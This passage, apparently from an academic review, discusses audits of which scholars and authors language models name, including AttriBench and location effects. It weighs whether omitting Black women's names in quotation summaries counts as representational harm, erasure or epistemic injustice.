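The researchers suggest that web search favours people who are easy to find online, and these people tend to be senior or to work in developed countries. Relying on search would then replace one uneven source with another. They recommend testing retrieval from academic sources instead. These sources could include less visible scholars, although ranking those scholars by citations would bring back much of the same inequality.

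Combining web search with a request for balance produced more diverse lists than search alone, but less diverse lists than the request alone. The combination also reduced factuality and usability more than search alone did. None of the tested settings improved both factuality and parity, so the most practical approach for a user who wants a wider range of names may be to ask for balance and then check each person.

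Web search is also a harder test than AttriBench's prompts with evidence, which always contained the right name. In a search for leading physicists, the system must first select whose pages to retrieve.

### Who is asking, and from where

The names a model lists can also depend on how the prompt describes the user. In *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models to name scholars in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Each prompt described the user as either a PhD student looking for an advisor or a director looking for people to hire, and placed them in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The prompts were in English, Spanish or German. They also varied in subfield, the seniority of the scholars and whether they asked for one, five or ten names.

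Each model answered the resulting 2,160 prompts ten times, for a total of 928,800 answers, of which about 86% were usable. The reference set was 6.7 million scholars from the Semantic Scholar database.

The user's location accounted for 24% of the variation in ethnic diversity and 31% of the variation in the diversity of countries, while language and role made almost no difference. The choice of model accounted for only 2–7% of the explained variation in the main measures of representation. Users in Japan received the least ethnically and geographically diverse lists, with the most prominent scholars. Ethnic parity was about 0.12 lower for users in Ecuador and South Africa than for users in Germany.

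But a location can work as an instruction. A student in Japan who asks for an advisor probably wants someone in Japan, and a suitable list of Japanese professors would score poorly on ethnic diversity. The differences are more worrying when they affect accuracy. The share of verified scholars who worked in the user's country was about 30 percentage points lower for users in Ecuador than for users in Germany, and about 18 points higher for users in Japan than for those in Germany.

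Gender parity rose by about 0.20 when the prompt asked for ten names instead of one, but much of this increase would occur even if the names were chosen at random. Suppose women make up 30% of a field and scholars are picked randomly. A list of one woman has a parity of 0.30 and a list of one man has a parity of 0.70, so the average for one-name lists is 0.58. For lists of ten, the average is 0.89. Random selection therefore scores much higher on longer lists, although it is equally fair at any length. Audits should compare lists of the same length, or compare each list with random lists of that length.

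The same arithmetic affects the study's comparison of models. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues added up four parity scores and found that even models that did well on both accuracy and representation reached only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4. Random selection would also fall well short of 4 on such short lists, so the gap from the maximum does not measure bias. The ranking is more informative. Some of the most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, were below the median for representation.

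### Testing search assistants as people use them

These audits mostly sent prompts directly to models, but many people use commercial assistants that determine when and what to search. *PaperAsk* (2025) evaluates such assistants through their web interfaces, where retrieval and writing happen together, out of view. It tests how reliably they find and read papers, but an audit of whose authorship they acknowledge could use the same approach.

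To find the source of a disparity, that audit would need to record the race and gender of both the authors whose work the assistant retrieved and the authors it named. If women wrote 30% of the retrieved papers but received 20% of the mentions, the assistant would have reduced their share when it wrote its answer. If they wrote only 20% of the retrieved papers, the search would be the step to examine.

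## Whether unequal credit is a representational harm

Finding the step at which an assistant drops women's names would help its developers close the gap, but would not show whether the gap harms anyone. Berman and colleagues think it does, and call unequal suppression "a particularly pernicious form of discrimination" because it takes credit away silently. They present AttriBench as a test of representational fairness. Whether they are right depends on what an author loses when a model leaves out her name, and on whether omitting something nobody asked for can be a harm.

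### Losing a resource and losing standing

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harms from representational harms in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem with Bias*. Katzman, Wang and colleagues restate the distinction in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023). In their version, an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. A representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect how people see a group, and therefore the group's standing in society.

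Crawford presented the distinction in a keynote at a large machine learning conference the same year. Gizmodo (2017) quoted her as saying that representational harm "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld". One of her examples was Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas, which was harmful although nobody lost a job or a loan because of it. She also described how one kind of harm can lead to the other. Latanya Sweeney had reported in 2013 that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association with crime is degrading in itself, and an employer who looks up an applicant might act on it.

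Lost credit can be both an allocation harm and a representational harm. Being named in an answer may bring an author readers, sales or invitations, so leaving the name out withholds a resource. It also slightly changes the reader's idea of who writes lines worth asking about. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines allocation harms broadly enough to include status as well as money and opportunities. Under that definition, unequal credit could be an allocation harm even if no author lost any income.

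Researchers often assert the material harm without measuring it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure it. Others justified studying stereotypes by imagining their later effects, such as those on the screening of job applicants. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, and their definition includes failing to recognise that a group exists. AttriBench partly follows this advice, since it measures whose names appear in answers and doesn't estimate lost income. But not naming Alice Walker in an answer is very different from denying that Black women exist, so the argument needs a more precise account of omission.

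### The six parts of erasure

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) define erasure as a de-emphasis of some target in an output that should reflect certain knowledge. To show that erasure has occurred, a researcher has to describe a better alternative, one that does less to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern.

Their main example is a news summary that describes a police killing with the words "He then died in an officer-involved shooting". A better summary would say that police officers shot and killed him. The target is the officers' role, which the wording de-emphasises by hiding who fired. The undesirable pattern is the news media's habit of playing down police violence. If the original article had not said who fired, it would be unreasonable to blame the summary for omitting this.

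The same six components apply to an answer that discusses Walker's line without naming her. The table compares the answer GPT-5.1 gave from memory with a hypothetical answer to a prompt that contains her name.

| Component | Name not in the prompt | Name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target: who or what loses emphasis | Walker, as the author of the line | The same |
| Object of analysis: where the loss occurs | The summary of the line's context | The same |
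| Background conditions: patterns that the output should not reproduce | A history of under-crediting women and Black authors | The same |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | Whatever a general-purpose assistant ought to know | The prompt, including her name |
| Alternative: a better output | A summary that names her from memory | A summary that repeats her name from the prompt |
| De-emphasis: how the output falls short of the alternative | It discusses the line but not its author | It omits a name that the prompt supplied |

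The case for harm is stronger when the prompt contains the author's name, because the model then has the information it needs to give the better answer. When the prompt omits the name, the case depends largely on what people can reasonably expect the model to know. It is reasonable to expect GPT-5.1 to credit Walker, since it named her when asked directly. Harm is harder to argue for an author whom the model cannot name even when asked directly.

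Liu, Goel and colleagues argue that a system's lack of knowledge does not automatically excuse an omission. People might expect a general-purpose system trained only on English, they argue, to answer questions about traditions recorded in other languages. The alternatives they consider can also include ones the system cannot produce. On this view, a model could erase a Black novelist even if it never learned that she wrote her best-known line. But if the base knowledge includes everything anyone has published, almost any gap in a model's knowledge could count as erasure, and it becomes hard to say what developers should have done differently.

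The case for harm is strongest when the prompt contains the authors' names, but that is mostly where the gaps between groups are smallest. GPT-5.1's gap between Black women and White men, for example, almost disappears when the names are in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick are the clearest cases of erasure, because their gaps remain large even with the names provided.

The background conditions also matter a lot. If a model leaves out an equally famous White man, the answer may look just like the one about Walker, but it doesn't repeat a history of under-crediting White men. People who think all writers deserve to be named may find this distinction strange. The definition partly accommodates them by counting an individual's own history, as when an automatic meeting summary leaves out an employee whose contributions colleagues have routinely overlooked. A little-known White man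 whose best line circulates under a celebrity's name could be a target on the same grounds.

Naming the wrong person can also erase an author. Liu, Goel and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT to list three female researchers in deep learning, and both included Yoshua Bengio, a man, in place of a woman. Much the same happens to Evelyn Beatrice Hall when a model credits her sentence to Voltaire. S_omit misses this kind of erasure because it counts only answers that name nobody.

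### Broader and narrower definitions

Earlier definitions of erasure are mostly shorter and broader. Dev and colleagues (2022) define it as a lack of adequate representation of members of a social group. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for leaving a culture out and for reducing it to a one-dimensional picture. It draws on the media scholar Tuchman, who called a community's absence from the media "symbolic annihilation".

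Qadri and colleagues asked a model which city to visit, giving a different interest each time, such as art or museums. In 280 answers, eight of 22 world regions never appeared, including Central, Western and Eastern Africa. London was the only city the model suggested in Northern Europe. A single recommendation leaves out nearly every city, so only the pattern across many answers is informative.

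GPT-5.1 omits White men in nearly half of its summaries, so a definition that treats omission alone as erasure would count them as erased too. Identifying a disadvantaged group requires comparing omission rates across groups.

The other half of the definition is simplification, which AttriBench does not test. The model recommended Southern Asia mainly to people interested in spirituality. A model could similarly name Black women when a quotation is about race or womanhood but leave them out when it is about love or work. Researchers could check for this by sorting the quotations by subject.

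Corvi and colleagues take a narrower approach based on speech act theory, J. L. Austin's account of what people do with words. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and one possible effect is that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat erasure as an act and the harm as its effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. Erasure makes the hierarchy look simpler, or the people in it more alike, than they are. Their example is a sentence denying that bisexuality is real.

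Leaving an author unnamed fits this account poorly. The list of erasing acts includes failing to recognise individuals or groups, which might cover it. But Corvi and colleagues also argue that language can entrench a hierarchy only if it foregrounds the hierarchy or a group within it, and a summary that mentions no author usually mentions no group either. They acknowledge that erasure is hard to identify because it often consists of an absence. Their framework also examines particular outputs, such as a single sentence denying that Black women write philosophy. It would need adapting to cover the differences in rates that AttriBench measures across many outputs.

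The six-component definition is therefore the most useful one for AttriBench. It covers absences, and it requires researchers to state what a better answer would look like. It does not specify which history matters or how much knowledge to expect of a model, so two people could apply it carefully and still disagree about the same answer.

### Authors as sources of knowledge

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 account of epistemic injustice gives another reason to object to missing credit. Epistemic injustice wrongs people in their capacity as knowers, and *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes its two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. In Flint, Michigan, for example, officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul, discoloured tap water before researchers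 found high levels of lead in it. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of a group's experience.

An omitted name doesn't fit either form neatly. A model that explains Walker's line sympathetically has not treated her as unreliable, and it may have understood her well, but she loses recognition as the source. A closer match is the philosopher Medina's idea of a recognition deficit, in which a group goes unseen, which Kay and colleagues mention in a footnote. Medina contrasts this with misrecognition, in which people see the group but believe false things about it. An author whose line circulates without her name suffers something like a recognition deficit, because people value what she said without knowing she said it.

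Another difficulty is that testimonial injustice, as Fricker describes it, depends on a listener's prejudice, and it is unclear whether a language model can be prejudiced. *Equity Bias* (2026) maintains that AI systems themselves commit both forms of injustice, while Kay and colleagues place more of the wrong in the relationship between models and their users. They argue that models reproduce the voices that dominate their training text, and that users then trust the models over the people those voices discredit. Their evidence for this mechanism is about misinformation. In one test, ChatGPT complied with 80 of 100 prompts that asked for false narratives. This is weak evidence about whether users think less of an author whom a summary leaves out.

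Fricker also argues that these injustices harm everyone, because they obstruct the spread of knowledge. Missing credit does this quite directly, since a reader who never learns Walker's name can't look for her other books, whatever the reason for the omission.

Critics of the theory of epistemic injustice say that Fricker did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas earlier. Kay and colleagues discuss one of them, Patricia Hill Collins, who emphasised the knowledge Black women gain from lived experience. Someone who learns about epistemic injustice only through Fricker knows who coined the term but may never hear of Collins. AttriBench cannot detect this kind of omission because it has a single correct author for each line.

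### One author and a pattern

We can infer little about any one answer from a gap between groups. If GPT-5.1 had omitted names as rarely for Black women as for White men, about 17 of every 64 omissions, or roughly a quarter, would not have happened, but we can't tell from the data which ones. The answer about Walker could be one of them, or it could be an omission that would have happened even at the White men's rate. The share is smaller for correct credit, where matching the White men's rate would have prevented only about seven of every 89 failures to credit Black women.

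This uncertainty would not matter to Katzman and colleagues, who argue that representational harms affect the standing of a whole group, not specific individuals. On that view, the pattern harms even a Black woman whom the model always names. Liu, Goel and colleagues found that most earlier work also identifies erasure through patterns, but they encourage researchers to consider when a single output is enough to identify it. The Walker example is a weak candidate because another run might have named her. A model that left her out every time, even when the prompt included her name, would be a much stronger candidate.

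### Whether the answer needed a name

The most direct objection is that a good answer about context may not need to name the author. The indirect prompt was "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written", and a further instruction limited each answer to one sentence, which left little room for detail. For a line from a political speech, naming the event might be more useful than naming the speaker. Berman and colleagues accept that neither naming nor omitting the author is necessarily correct.

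However, the prompt is a question about how someone came to write the line, which is hard to answer without saying who it was. A pattern can also be unfair even if each decision within it is acceptable. A newspaper editor short of space may reasonably cut any one byline, but it would be unfair to cut women's bylines more often than men's.

This comparison works only if the articles are otherwise similar. Berman and colleagues did not match quotations by genre, so the author may be more relevant to the White men's quotations.

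If neither answer is wrong in itself, the better alternative has to be a pattern of equal credit, which a developer could produce by making the model worse. Suppose GPT-5.1 omitted everyone's name as often as it omits Black women's. The gap would disappear, but no Black woman would receive any more credit. Someone who objects to the difference in standing might accept this result, but someone who thinks authors deserve credit for their work would want the model to name everyone more often.

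### Whether the model only mirrors its sources

A model may omit some authors more often because its training text does. Crawford's keynote responds to the defence that the model only mirrors that text. She asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work" when people correct a system's outputs, and whether they assume the world is already neutral despite years of discrimination. Under the definition by Liu, Goel and colleagues, mirroring is no defence, because reproducing an undesirable pattern is part of what makes an omission erasure.

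The objection is more persuasive as a point about blame, since a company that did not create the pattern may be less responsible for it than the people who did. But Kay and colleagues point out that a model adds to the problem by repeating the pattern to a very large audience with an air of objectivity, and that the results can be hard to correct. Companies also choose their assistants' instructions, and a simple hint to mention authors nearly eliminated the gaps when the authors' names were in the prompt.

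Some evidence weakens the objection that models simply reproduce disparities in their training data. The gender gap in which physicists models recognize does not appear in which physicists have Wikipedia pages, and Black women's names appear online beside their quotations about as often as White men's. But neither comparison used the models' actual training data, so this evidence does not refute the objection.

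### Whether anyone's beliefs or career change

AttriBench measures what models write, and a gap in outputs does not show that readers think differently or that authors lose work. How much this limitation matters depends on the definition of harm. Chien and Danks (2024), whose work Corvi and colleagues discuss, define representational harms as effects on people's psychological states. By that definition, AttriBench identifies a possible cause of harm but not harm itself. Corvi and colleagues think an output can entrench a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, before anyone's beliefs have changed. Their view makes harm easier to establish, but it is hard to see how a summary that nobody reads could entrench anything.

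The effect on careers depends on what readers do with a name. Suppose 1,000 people ask GPT-5.1 about lines by White men and another 1,000 ask about lines by Black women. At the measured rates, 183 people in the first group and 114 in the second would learn the right name. If one in 20 of them then looked for the author's work, the men would gain about nine readers and the women about six. If only one in 2,000 did, the difference would be negligible except across a huge number of questions. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and finding the real one would require a study of readers.

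Such a study could randomly assign people to read summaries that omit authors' names either at a model's actual rates for each group or at the same rate for every group. Researchers could then ask participants whom they remembered, record whose work they looked up, and have them estimate how many notable writers are Black women. They could also ask who participants thought had written the uncredited lines. If people tend to imagine a White man when they see no name, omission would harm Black women more than White men even at equal rates. Corvi and colleagues recommend studying a related harm, reduced participation in public life, through experiments on human behaviour over time, because researchers cannot measure it from outputs alone.

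### Whether authors want the label

To find a racial gap, researchers must assign authors a race, and some authors may not want this. Katzman and colleagues regard denying people the ability to identify themselves as a separate concern that can lead to representational harms. They also warn against treating social groups as natural and fixed. AttriBench does both to some extent, because its labels do not come from the authors and its categories are fixed.

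Katzman and colleagues found that attempts to reduce one representational harm can conflict with attempts to reduce another. Such a conflict arises here because researchers can't tell whether models credit Black women less often without labeling authors by race and gender, and this may place some authors in categories they reject. Researchers can lessen the conflict by using authors' public descriptions of themselves where they exist, allowing corrections, and publishing results only for groups.

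The conflict is mostly about measurement, because a model can name Walker without mentioning her race or gender. Developers can instruct a model to mention authors when they are relevant without knowing anyone's race or gender, but they would need that information to check that the instruction works equally well for every group.
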